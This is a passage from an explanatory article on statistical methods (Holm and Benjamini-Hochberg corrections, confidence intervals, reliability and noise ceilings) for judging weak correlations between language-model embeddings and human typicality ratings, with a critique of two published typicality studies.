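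Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the similarities between layers, so the threshold depends on how much they overlap. With 50 items, the best of 20 independent layers would need a ρ a little over 0.4 to be significant, while the best of 20 identical layers would need 0.28, as in a single test. *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness* uses the same approach for brain activity over time. It groups neighbouring significant time points into clusters and stores the largest cluster statistic from each permutation, so it makes only one comparison at the end.

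Alternatively, a researcher can choose the layer without looking at the ratings used to test it, as Shani and colleagues did, or choose it on half of the categories and test it on the other half. But none of this helps if researchers don't report the layers they tried and dropped.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is 0.01 or less.

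Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, found a way to reject more hypotheses with the same protection. With m tests, the procedure is:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m. If it is larger than that, stop and reject nothing.
3. Otherwise reject that hypothesis and compare the next p-value with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
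4. At the first p-value above its threshold, stop. That hypothesis and all the remaining ones stand.

Suppose five categories have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. Without any correction, four are significant.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Result under Holm | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | rejected | 0.020 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | rejected | 0.044 |
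| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | stop | 0.060 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | not rejected | 0.060 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | not rejected | 0.200 |

One category passes Bonferroni and two pass Holm. Holm's procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, which here is 0.020. If the last p-value had been 0.045 instead of 0.200, it still would not have passed, even though it would have been below its own threshold of 0.05.

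The adjusted p-values in the last column give the same result, but readers can compare them directly with 0.05. Each is the original p-value multiplied by the number of hypotheses remaining at that step (5 × 0.004, 4 × 0.011, 3 × 0.020 and so on), except that an adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it. If the fourth p-value had been 0.025, for example, its adjusted value would have been 0.060 and not 2 × 0.025 = 0.050. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, promoted adjusted p-values because they suspected that researchers had neglected Holm's method for not giving them p-values to report.

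To see why the thresholds can loosen without letting in more errors, suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. The chance that a particular one of them has a p-value of 0.05/m₀ or less is at most 0.05/m₀. Boole's inequality says that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on one another. The chance that at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses has a p-value that low is therefore at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀ = 0.05.

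In the other 95% of cases, every true null hypothesis has a p-value above 0.05/m₀. When Holm's procedure first reaches one of them, it has rejected only false hypotheses, so all m₀ true ones remain and the current threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. The p-value is above that threshold, so the procedure stops without a false positive. This holds however the tests depend on one another, so it covers overlapping layers, related models and categories that share words.

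Holm recommended replacing Bonferroni's method wherever it was in use, since his own never rejects fewer hypotheses. In his example, four of ten hypotheses are true, four are false by six standard errors, and two are false by three. The probability of detecting both of the last two is 0.439 with Bonferroni's method and 0.565 with Holm's. The gain is small when no effect is large, because Holm's thresholds loosen only after a rejection.

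*The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that one-step methods other than Bonferroni's can also be made sequential, given a simple condition on how the thresholds change. With the maximum-statistic test, for example, a researcher can reject the layers above the threshold, recompute the maxima over the remaining layers, and test those layers against the new, lower threshold. This usually has more power than Holm's method when layers overlap heavily, because Holm's thresholds allow for the worst possible dependence.

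### Accepting a share of false positives

In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a less strict aim than preventing even one false positive. They control the expected share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses, and count this share as zero when nothing is rejected. Their procedure sorts the p-values from m tests and compares the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/m. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and rejects the hypothesis it belongs to and every hypothesis with a smaller p-value.

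For the five categories, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The largest p-value within its threshold is 0.030, the fourth smallest, so four categories pass, as many as without any correction. The procedure starts with the largest p-value and works down until one is within its threshold, then passes that one and all smaller ones. The smallest p-value would therefore have passed even if it had been 0.0105, which is above its threshold of 0.01.

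Four rejections with this method carry a weaker guarantee than two with Holm's. Holm's method limits the probability that the list of significant categories contains any mistake to 5%. Benjamini and Hochberg's method limits the average share of mistakes in the list, over many studies, to 5%. If every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is a mistake and the two guarantees are the same.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the difference with 15 comparisons from a trial of two treatments for heart attack. The trial's report had claimed lower mortality based on a p-value of 0.0095. Bonferroni's correction rejects three of the 15 hypotheses, while the false-discovery method rejects those three and the one about mortality. They argued that family-wise control is needed when one wrong result would make the overall conclusion wrong, but that a general conclusion based on many results can still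 be right if a few of them are wrong.

The claim that a particular layer reflects typicality depends on one result, so it needs control of the family-wise error rate. A survey of which categories show some correlation can control the false discovery rate instead. However, Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 proof that their procedure controls this rate assumes independent tests, and tests on neighbouring layers are not independent. Holm's method controls the family-wise error rate without that assumption.

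### Choosing the family

Every correction depends on which tests count as one family, and researchers have to judge that for themselves. Benjamini and Hochberg divided the heart-attack trial's hypotheses into four families of 11, 8, 6 and 15, according to the question each family addressed. Brain studies also define families differently. *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex* treats each brain region as a separate family and corrects across the models compared within it. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* puts 74 regions and three phases of a task into a single family of 222 tests, with a threshold of about 0.0002.

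The choice matters a great deal for typicality data. For a category of 31 items, the table below shows the ρ needed to pass the strictest threshold, calculated with the t approximation. The last column shows the probability of passing if the true correlation is 0.3. This probability is calculated with Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), whose values are approximately normally distributed with variance 1.06/(n − 3).

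| Family | Tests | Strictest threshold | ρ needed | Chance of detecting a true 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 38% |
| All layers, one category | 20 | 0.0025 | 0.52 | 8% |
| All categories, one layer | 34 | 0.0015 | 0.55 | 6% |
| All categories and layers | 680 | 0.00007 | 0.65 | 1% |

Such a study has little power (the probability of detecting a real correlation) even before correction, and almost none after it. It also needs many more than 5,000 shuffles, because the p-value from 5,000 can't go below 0.0002, which is too high for any of 680 tests to pass the first step. The minimum is 13,599 shuffles, but *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* used ten times the minimum, which here would be about 136,000.

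A family should contain all the tests that could have supported the claim. If a researcher would have claimed that "the model represents typicality" after a significant result in any category at any layer, the family is all 680 tests. Restricting it to the 20 layers of the category with the best results would be another way of reporting only the best result. A claim about birds alone can have its own smaller family if the researcher made it before looking at the data.

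Researchers can recover power by running fewer tests. One way is to average ρ over the 34 categories at a layer chosen in advance, then shuffle the ratings within each category and recompute the average. This single test uses all 1,049 items, and shuffling within categories keeps differences between categories from creating a correlation. If the categories are about equal in size, an average ρ of 0.06 would be significant, although no single category could reach significance with a weak correlation.

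Another way is to divide the 5% unequally. Holm showed that his method still works if some hypotheses get a larger share. A researcher who expects typicality to appear at layer 12 could give that layer a weight of 19 and the other 19 layers a weight of 1 each. Layer 12 would then have a threshold of 0.025 at the first step, and every other layer would have a threshold of 0.0013. The researcher has to fix the weights before seeing the results.

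### What corrections leave open

Small correlations can remain significant after correction when the sample is large. With 40 tests, the strictest threshold in Holm's procedure is 0.05/40 = 0.00125, or a z of 3.23. With 1,049 items, a ρ of 3.23/√1048, or about 0.10, meets that threshold. The required ρ rises only to 0.12 with 680 tests and to 0.17 with a million. In a sample of this size, significance after Holm-Bonferroni correction means that a correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, even given the number of tests, but it may still be too small to matter.

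Failing the correction also does not show that ρ is zero. Holm noted that accepting a null hypothesis is not a discovery, because the procedure limits the probability of false positives and not the probability of missing a real effect. In the example with five categories, the one with p = 0.020 fails, with an adjusted value of 0.060. It would have passed if the researcher had tested only that category, because the other four tests raise the standard of evidence without changing ρ or the items. A category of 31 birds with a ρ of 0.30 has a p-value of 0.10 before any correction, and the data fit a true correlation of 0.5 about as well as a true correlation of zero. A confidence interval shows the range of correlations compatible with the data directly.

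## Judging the size of a weak correlation

A category of 31 birds with a ρ of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. If researchers repeated the study many times with fresh samples of birds, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true correlation. To get an interval, they apply Fisher's transformation to ρ, which here gives 0.203, then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors:

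standard error = √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3))

With 31 items, the standard error is 0.191, so the limits are −0.171 and 0.577 on the transformed scale, which convert back to correlations of −0.17 and 0.52. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* uses the same formula and cites earlier work in which such intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

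| Items | ρ | Significant at 5%? | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.20 | no | −0.17 to 0.52 |
| 31 | 0.38 | yes | 0.02 to 0.65 |
| 1,049 | 0.07 | yes | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| 1,049 | 0.20 | yes | 0.14 to 0.26 |

A correlation's confidence interval is more informative than whether it is significant. The ρ of 0.07 is significant, but its interval excludes values above 0.13, which is good evidence that the true correlation is small. The ρ of 0.20 with 31 items is not significant, but the true correlation could still be 0.5.

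Significance can also mislead researchers when they compare categories. Suppose birds have a ρ of 0.38 and furniture a ρ of 0.20, with 31 items each. Only the correlation for birds is significant, but a difference this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.47), so the data don't show that the model matches human judgments better for birds. Estimating a correlation of 0.20 to within 0.1 takes about 365 items, nearly twelve times as many as the average category has.

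### Correctly ordered pairs

Even a precise ρ is hard to picture. The share of pairs that the model orders as people do is more concrete. For two birds drawn at random, this share is the chance that the bird with the higher cosine also has the higher typicality rating. If the scores are unrelated, it is 50%.

Kendall's τ gives this share exactly, as (1 + τ)/2, but many papers report only ρ. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, collect formulas that link the two coefficients when the scores are jointly normal, which means that their scatterplot forms an elliptical cloud that is densest in the middle. For large samples, the conversion goes through Pearson's r:

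r = 2 sin(πρ/6),  τ = (2/π) arcsin r

If model scores and human ratings follow a bivariate normal distribution, a Spearman ρ of 0.20 corresponds to a Pearson r of 0.209 and a Kendall τ of 0.134. With that τ, the model orders about 57% of pairs the same way people do.

| ρ | Pairs ordered as people order them | ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 53% | 1% |
| 0.20 | 57% | 4% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 9% |
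| 0.38 | 63% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 64% |

For weak correlations, the share of pairs the model orders correctly is very close to ½ + ρ/3. A category of 31 birds has 465 pairs. With a ρ of 0.20, the model orders about 264 of them correctly, 31 more than expected from guessing.

Some of the model's ordering errors matter little, because people rated the two birds almost equally. But the model also does poorly on pairs with clearly different ratings. Again assuming normality, if one bird is a standard deviation above the average typicality and another is a standard deviation below, the model orders them correctly only 62% of the time.

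The conversion can be inaccurate when the scores are not jointly normal. It works well for the six birds used earlier to illustrate ρ, where a ρ of 0.66 converts to 74% and the actual share is 11 of 15 pairs, or 73%. The alternative ranking that badly misplaced robin also had 11 correct pairs, but its ρ of 0.43 converts to only 65%. Xu and colleagues also give limits that hold for any distribution. In a long list without ties, a ρ of 0.20 can occur with anywhere from 40% to 73% of pairs in the right order. It is therefore better to count the pairs when the data are available and to use the conversion only for published results.

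Squaring a ρ of 0.20 gives 4%, which sounds much worse than 57%, although both figures describe the same data. Since ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, ρ² is the share of the variance in the human *ranks* that a straight-line fit to the model's ranks accounts for. Predicting the human ranks from that line would give errors only about 2% smaller than guessing the middle rank for every bird, since √(1 − 0.04) is 0.98.

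The 4% is neither the share of birds that the model ranks correctly nor a measure of how much of the human notion of typicality it has. Squaring removes the sign, so a model that tends to reverse the human order gets the same 4%. Squaring also exaggerates differences between correlations. When ρ rises from 0.10 to 0.30, ρ² grows ninefold, while the advantage over guessing grows from 3 percentage points to 10.

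### Rater reliability

Part of the gap between ρ and 1 comes from the ratings. If ten people rate penguin, their average will differ a little from the average that ten other people would have given, and no model can predict that difference. The reliability of the averages is the expected correlation between the averages from two such groups.

Researchers seldom have a second group, so they divide the one they have into random halves, average each half's ratings and correlate the two lists. Each half contains only half of the raters, which makes its averages noisier than those of the whole group. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for this. If the halves correlate at h,

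reliability = 2h / (1 + h)

A correlation of 0.67 between halves thus gives a reliability of 0.80. The result depends on how the group is split, so researchers repeat the procedure with different splits. *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2026) applies it to brain recordings, randomly dividing the trials 500 times and reporting the median of the corrected correlations.

Average ratings can be reliable even when individual raters agree poorly. With ten raters, the average has a reliability of 0.80 if the mean correlation between pairs of raters is only 0.29.

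Charles Spearman published a formula in 1904 for how much unreliability lowers a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

*Accounting for Experimental Noise* explains why the correction for noise works. Unrelated random errors cancel out, on average, in the numerator of Pearson's r, but they increase the denominator by adding to the variance of both lists. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two lists' reliabilities therefore gives an estimate of the true correlation.

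Noise in the human ratings can explain only a small part of a weak correlation. A fixed model with a fixed readout gives the same cosine every time, so its reliability is 1 and only the reliability of the ratings needs correcting for. If that is 0.80, an observed correlation of 0.20 corrects to 0.20/√0.80, or 0.22. For a true correlation of 0.80 to appear as 0.20, the ratings' reliability would have to be (0.20/0.80)², or about 0.06. Ten raters would produce a reliability that low only if their ratings correlated with each other at less than 0.01 on average, and nobody would use such ratings as a standard.

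A researcher who considers the sentence frame arbitrary could also measure how well cosines from different frames agree. If that reliability were 0.50, the corrected correlation would rise to 0.32.

Spearman derived the correction formula for use with Pearson's r. Random errors affect ranks less evenly, because they reorder birds with similar ratings but leave birds with very different ratings in place. Researchers still use the formula for rank correlations, as *The reliability paradox* does for tests of self-control. This seems harmless for weak correlations. Assuming normality, converting the ρ of 0.20 to an r of 0.209, correcting that, and converting back also gives 0.22.

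The correction can't make up for a small sample, because it also widens the confidence interval. With 31 birds, the corrected interval runs from −0.19 to 0.58. Corrected values can also exceed 1, the maximum possible correlation. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated tasks had a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

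The reliability is an estimate. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, shows that the usual confidence interval is too narrow because it treats the reliability as known. In one example with reliabilities of 0.5, a correlation of 0.6 and samples of 100, allowing for this uncertainty reduces the lower limit from 0.95 to 0.84. The extra term in Moss's formula is proportional to the squared correlation, so it makes little difference when the correlation is weak.

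### Noise ceilings

A researcher can report the noise ceiling alongside ρ instead of correcting ρ. If the average ratings have a reliability of 0.80, even a model whose scores matched the true typicality of every bird would correlate with the ratings at only √0.80, or 0.89. A ρ of 0.20 is far below that ceiling.

Another way to estimate the ceiling is to compare each participant with the group average. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) correlates each participant's data with the average of all the other participants to get a lower bound, and with the average of everyone to get an upper bound. The upper bound is slightly too high because each person's own data are part of the average, as *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* notes.

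These bounds apply to predictions of one person's judgments, and the ceiling for predicting an average is much higher. With the ten raters above, a perfect model would correlate at only about 0.53 with a single rater but 0.89 with the average of all ten. Judging a model's correlation with average ratings against the single-rater ceiling would make the model look far better than it is.

The THINGS collection of images, which covers 1,854 kinds of object, includes one of the largest sets of human similarity judgments. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, describe 4.70 million odd-one-out choices among three objects, made by 12,340 people recruited online. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, estimated a ceiling on how accurately a model could predict such choices, using 1,000 triplets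 each judged by about 30 people. They compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the others who judged the same triplet. The two matched 67.8% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

A model's result looks different when compared with the ceiling. Hebart and colleagues fitted vectors for the objects that predicted 64.13% of new choices, and their estimates of the ceiling range from 67.67% to 68.91%. The vectors therefore cover nearly nine tenths of the distance from guessing to the ceiling, although 64.13% seems mediocre on its own.

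When the same person saw a triplet twice, the two answers matched 86.34% of the time. This figure is probably too high, since people saw only 16 to 20 other triplets in between and may have remembered their answers. But the gap between it and the 67.8% ceiling suggests that much of the disagreement in the dataset comes from lasting differences between people. A model of one person could therefore exceed that ceiling, which applies only to predictions of people in general.

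People agreed much more closely in a study of SAE latents. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that explains what text activates a latent and how the latent affects the model's output. Two researchers rated the plausibility of 40 such explanations from 1 to 5, without seeing each other's ratings or the system's scores. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.865, and the system's scores correlated with theirs nearly as highly, at 0.809 and 0.777.

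The 0.865 estimates the reliability of one person's ratings, so a perfect score could exceed it, reaching about √0.865, or 0.93, with either researcher. The 95% interval for the 0.865 is also wide, from 0.73 to 0.93, because only 40 explanations were rated. Liu and colleagues deliberately included latents with low, middle and high scores, which probably made agreement higher than it would be in a random sample. Agreement also depends on the question. When the same two researchers sorted the latents by whether input and output had the same meaning, related meanings or no clear connection, they chose the same label for only 70%.

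A researcher needs the individual typicality ratings, not just the published averages, to estimate a ceiling for typicality, which neither figure provides.

### "Weak", "moderate" and "strong"

The usual labels come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called correlations of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. According to *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Cohen wanted a medium effect to be noticeable to a careful observer with the naked eye, and he used everyday comparisons such as the heights of women and men. He preferred that researchers compare their results with earlier studies in the same area. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* quotes his condition that the cut-offs be used "only when no better basis for estimating the index is available".

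Later researchers tried to base the labels on data. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* found a median correlation of 0.17 in ten journals, with a quarter of the correlations below 0.08 and a quarter above 0.33. *Proposing Necessary but Not Sufficient Conditions Analysis* cites a survey of 708 correlations from meta-analyses, with a median of 0.19. A correlation of 0.20 is slightly above both medians, and an example sentence in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) describes an r of 0.20 between self-esteem and extraversion as "moderate".

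That label doesn't apply to language models. Self-esteem and extraversion are different traits, so researchers don't expect them to correlate at 0.9. But a researcher who uses a cosine to measure typicality and compares it with human judgments has two supposed measures of the same thing, which should agree far more closely. The surveys' results also depend on which correlations researchers choose to report. In the journals study, the median was 0.29 among correlations reported as significant and 0.06 among those reported as non-significant.

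Results from similar comparisons are a better guide. GloVe vectors reach correlations between 0.27 and 0.74 on the word-pair collections described earlier, and the object vectors learned from human behaviour predict typicality with a median correlation of 0.55. Ogg and Wolmetz (2024), in *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, asked two older language models to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 67 words. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.46 and GPT-4's at 0.70. These ratings are the models' answers, not scores computed from their internal states, but they show that a language model's ratings can correlate with human ratings at well above 0.20.

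The most informative comparison is between the model's ρ, a ceiling and a simple baseline, all measured on the same items. The baseline could be the ρ from word frequency, static embeddings or an untrained copy of the network. Suppose a model has a ρ of 0.20, which is small by Cohen's labels whatever the ceiling and baseline are. If the ceiling is 0.89 and word frequency alone reaches 0.15, the model has covered 0.05 of the 0.74 between them, or 7%. If the ceiling were 0.25 and the baseline 0, the same ρ would cover 80%.

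### When small correlations matter

Some psychologists argue that researchers are too quick to dismiss small correlations. *Meaningful Associations Redux* (2025) says they can be important when they affect very many people, when the outcome is grave, or when they add up over time. Aspirin's association with heart attack risk is only about 0.03, but the drug is inexpensive and heart attacks can be fatal. Robert Abelson gave the classic example of a small correlation adding up in 1985. A baseball player's season average correlates at just 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat, explaining about 0.3% of the variance, yet over the many turns in a season, better batters get clearly more hits.

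Critics reply that the claim that small effects accumulate needs evidence. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* warns that the argument could otherwise justify any small effect. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, show that Abelson's example depends on restrictive assumptions that psychological data are unlikely to meet, and that long-term effects can be smaller than those seen on one occasion.

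Accumulation mostly fails for typicality scores because recomputing a score reproduces its error. A batter's luck changes from one turn to the next, but the cosine between "penguin" and "bird" is the same every time a researcher computes it. Averaging helps only when the scores have different errors. If twenty scores each correlated with typicality at 0.20 and had independent errors, their average would correlate with it at about 0.67. Averaging scores from twenty neighbouring layers would help much less, because their errors are largely the same.

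The argument works better when the question is whether any relationship exists. If a theory implies that a readout contains no information about typicality, a reliable ρ of 0.10 counts against the theory, as long as the researcher has ruled out other causes such as word frequency. Consistent results make the evidence stronger. *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides* (2025) reports correlations between 0.04 and 0.18 that remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, and defends them partly because the same themes cluster together across separate analyses. Similarly, a ρ near 0.15 in almost all of the 34 typicality categories would be much more convincing than a ρ of 0.40 in two of them and no correlation in the rest. But with a ρ of 0.15, the model would order only about 55% of pairs within a category as people do, which is weak support for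 any claim that it ranks birds or furniture the way people do.

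## Two studies of typicality in language models

Most of the typicality correlations Shani and colleagues report are below 0.15. Their study, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most are decoders, which predict the next token from the text before it, as the models behind chatbots do. Others, such as BERT, are encoders, which read a whole sentence at once to build representations of its words. The study compares these models with two sets of static embeddings, GloVe and Word2Vec (2013).

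The human ratings come from two studies by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, published in 1973 and 1975, and from Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg's 1978 paper "Natural categories: Well defined or fuzzy sets?" By a strict definition, a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, so people who rate the two differently must be using something other than the definition. Shani and colleagues digitised the ratings and published them as a single dataset, which Bolik and colleagues reused in August 2026 with a different readout.

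### Sorting items into categories

Both studies also asked an easier question: do a model's vectors put birds with birds and furniture with furniture? The researchers hid the category labels, had an algorithm divide the items into as many clusters as there are human categories, and compared the clusters with the labels. They measured the agreement with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones:

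AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much an item's cluster reveals about its human category. E is the average of I over random groupings with the same cluster sizes. H is the larger of the two groupings' entropies, a value that I reaches only if the groupings are identical.

Suppose the items are robin, hawk, lamp and rug, and the algorithm divides them into two pairs, which it can do in three ways. One division matches the human categories, so I is 1 bit. The other two put a bird and a piece of furniture in each pair, so knowing an item's cluster doesn't help predict its category, and I is 0. E is the average of I over the three divisions, 1/3, and H is 1. The matching division has an AMI of 1, and each of the others has (0 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = −0.5. The average AMI over the three divisions is 0, as it should be for guessing.

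Bolik and colleagues report the AMI of eight models. The last column gives the range over each model's SAEs.

| Model | Static embeddings, cosine | Best layer, cosine | Best layer, SAE overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.39–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.36–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.27–0.44 |
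| GPT-2 Small | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Static embeddings sort the items into categories poorly, but every model has a layer that does much better. Choosing the best layer inflates the scores slightly, though with this many items it could hardly raise a chance-level AMI to 0.3. SAE overlap usually recovers the categories a little less well than cosine similarity does, and only 4 of the 35 SAEs beat their own model's cosine value.

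Shani and colleagues likewise found that every model did better than random clustering on average across the three datasets. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, often matched or beat decoders many times its size, and Word2Vec and GloVe did as well as the best layers of modern models.

### The typicality correlations

For typicality, Shani and colleagues computed the cosine between each item and its category name in the static embeddings and at the layer with the highest AMI. The table shows some of their results, with an asterisk for p < 0.05. The last two rows are medians of the coefficients they published for 25 decoders.

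| Model and readout | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.442* | 0.349* | 0.437* |
| GloVe | 0.315* | 0.333* | 0.350* |
| CLIP text encoder, static | 0.527* | 0.315* | 0.286* |
| CLIP text encoder, best-clustering layer | 0.128 | 0.055 | 0.152* |
| BERT-large, static | 0.378* | 0.275* | 0.250* |
| BERT-large, best-clustering layer | −0.120 | 0.148* | 0.026 |
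| Llama 3 70B, static | 0.148 | 0.161* | 0.155* |
| Llama 3 70B, best-clustering layer | −0.108 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| Median decoder, static | 0.112 | 0.087 | 0.080 |
| Median decoder, best-clustering layer | 0.032 | 0.092 | 0.039 |

The text encoder of CLIP, a system that learns to match images with captions, has the highest correlation of any model on the 1973 ratings, though it has only 63 million parameters. Among the decoders, 59 of the 75 static coefficients are below 0.15. A few exceed 0.20 on the 1973 ratings, but on the two later datasets the highest is 0.199, for Gemma 2 9B.

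Word2Vec's results show that the ratings from the 1970s are not too noisy to predict and that the cosine with a category name can reflect typicality, so the weak correlations need another explanation. Word2Vec's correlation with the 1978 ratings is 0.44, enough to order about 65% of pairs correctly if the scores are roughly normal. The median decoder's correlation is 0.08, enough to order about 53% correctly.

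Splitting words into tokens doesn't seem to explain the difference between encoders and decoders either. BERT's tokenizer breaks each item into 1.65 tokens on average and Llama's into 2.19, so Llama's static vector for an item is more often an average of fragments. Gemma's tokenizer averages 1.65, the same as BERT's, yet the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model has static correlations of only 0.069, 0.078 and 0.007.

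Shani and colleagues write that correlations weaken substantially from the static embeddings to the best-clustering layer. They infer that models encode the boundaries between categories and the structure within them at different layers. BERT and CLIP fit this description well. The decoders fit it less well, since their median correlation barely changes on the 1975 ratings. T5 has an encoder, as BERT and CLIP do, but its correlation rises from 0.178 to 0.282 on the 1978 ratings.

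### One coefficient per dataset

Shani and colleagues give one coefficient for each model and dataset and describe no averaging over categories, so they seem to have pooled all the items in each dataset into a single ranking. The asterisks that mark significance fit this reading. On the 1973 ratings, a ρ of 0.280 is not significant and one of 0.301 is, which implies a sample of 43 to 49 items. The same reasoning gives about 545 to 570 items for the 1975 ratings and about 420 to 495 for the 1978 ratings. These ranges add up to a total consistent with the full 1,049 items, and single categories would be far too small to produce them.

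In a dataset with ten categories of equal size, about nine in ten pairs of items come from different categories. A pooled ρ therefore depends mostly on comparisons such as robin with lamp, so the tables don't show how well any model ranks birds against other birds.

According to the captions of the two typicality tables, a higher human score means a *less* typical item. If so, a positive ρ would mean that penguins are closer to "bird" than robins are. But Shani and colleagues treat positive values as agreement, and it would be strange if Word2Vec consistently gave atypical items higher scores. They probably reversed the scale before computing ρ, and the captions describe the original ratings. The captions also define the model's score as the cosine between an item and the centre of its cluster, but the description of the method uses the category name. Anyone who reuses the ratings should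 check their direction, since a mistake would reverse the sign of every result.

### Which values are significant

Of the 99 static coefficients, 44 are significant at the 0.05 level: 6 on the 1973 ratings, 23 on the 1975 ratings and 15 on the 1978 ratings. These counts rise with the number of items rated and have little to do with the strength of the correlations. The median decoder has its highest static ρ on the 1973 ratings, where only one decoder's correlation is significant. At the best-clustering layer, leaving out Word2Vec and GloVe, 31 of 93 coefficients are significant, including a negative one for Gemma 2 27B.

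Shani and colleagues mention no correction for multiple tests. If every null hypothesis were true, about five of the 99 static coefficients would be significant on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 44. However, the tests are far from independent, because related models have similar embeddings. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, have identical coefficients to three decimal places on both of the later datasets. With the sample sizes inferred above, about 20 of the 44 would remain significant after Holm's correction, and most of those come from BERT, T5, CLIP, Word2Vec and GloVe.

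BERT's 0.378, the highest correlation among the ordinary language models, comes from the smallest dataset, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.6. The estimates from the later datasets, 0.275 and 0.250, are based on around ten times as many items, so they are more trustworthy.

For decoders, the cosine between an item and its category name poorly predicts typicality in the pooled data at both points tested. On the 1975 ratings, the median static ρ is 0.087, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.17, so even a correlation of 0.2 is unlikely for a typical decoder. The 1973 ratings add little, because the interval around their median runs from about −0.2 to 0.4.

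### From correlations to a claim about geometry

Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion in their abstract, where they refer to "fundamental differences between artificial and natural intelligence". They are more cautious when discussing the typicality results. There they write that no type of model robustly reproduces human typicality "using this measure", and that the factors behind a model's similarities may differ from the criteria people use.

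The broader conclusion also rests on a measure of compression. Shani and colleagues score a grouping of items by adding its complexity and its distortion, and a lower total means a more efficient grouping. Complexity is the information, in bits, needed to identify an item's cluster. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster. Putting 1,024 items into one cluster gives a complexity of 0 bits but leaves all of their variance as distortion. Giving each item its own cluster removes the distortion but raises the complexity to 10 bits. The best groupings lie between these extremes.

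The models' clusters score lower than human categories at most numbers of clusters. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because these are useful for inference and communication. On this account, the typicality correlations are weak because the models compress so much.

Part of this advantage is probably built into the comparison. Shani and colleagues formed the model clusters with k-means, which is designed to minimise the squared distance between items and their cluster centres, the same quantity as the distortion. Human categories come without vectors, so computing their distortion presumably requires a model's vectors for the items. Any human grouping that differs from the tightest clusters in those vectors then has higher distortion, whatever the reason for the difference.

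The compression score does not seem to predict general ability. Across 13 models, its correlation with results on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, was −0.20 (p = 0.51). Shani and colleagues take this as evidence that compression and benchmark performance are separate properties. With so few models, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.4, so a fairly strong relationship is also possible.

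They acknowledge that the analysis is mainly in English and covers text and not images, that other models might behave differently, and that human categorisation data may be biased or incomplete. They also check different sentence frames and ways of pooling tokens, but the box plots comparing pooling methods show AMI, so the plots don't establish that the typicality correlations are equally stable.

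### Replacing cosine with shared latents

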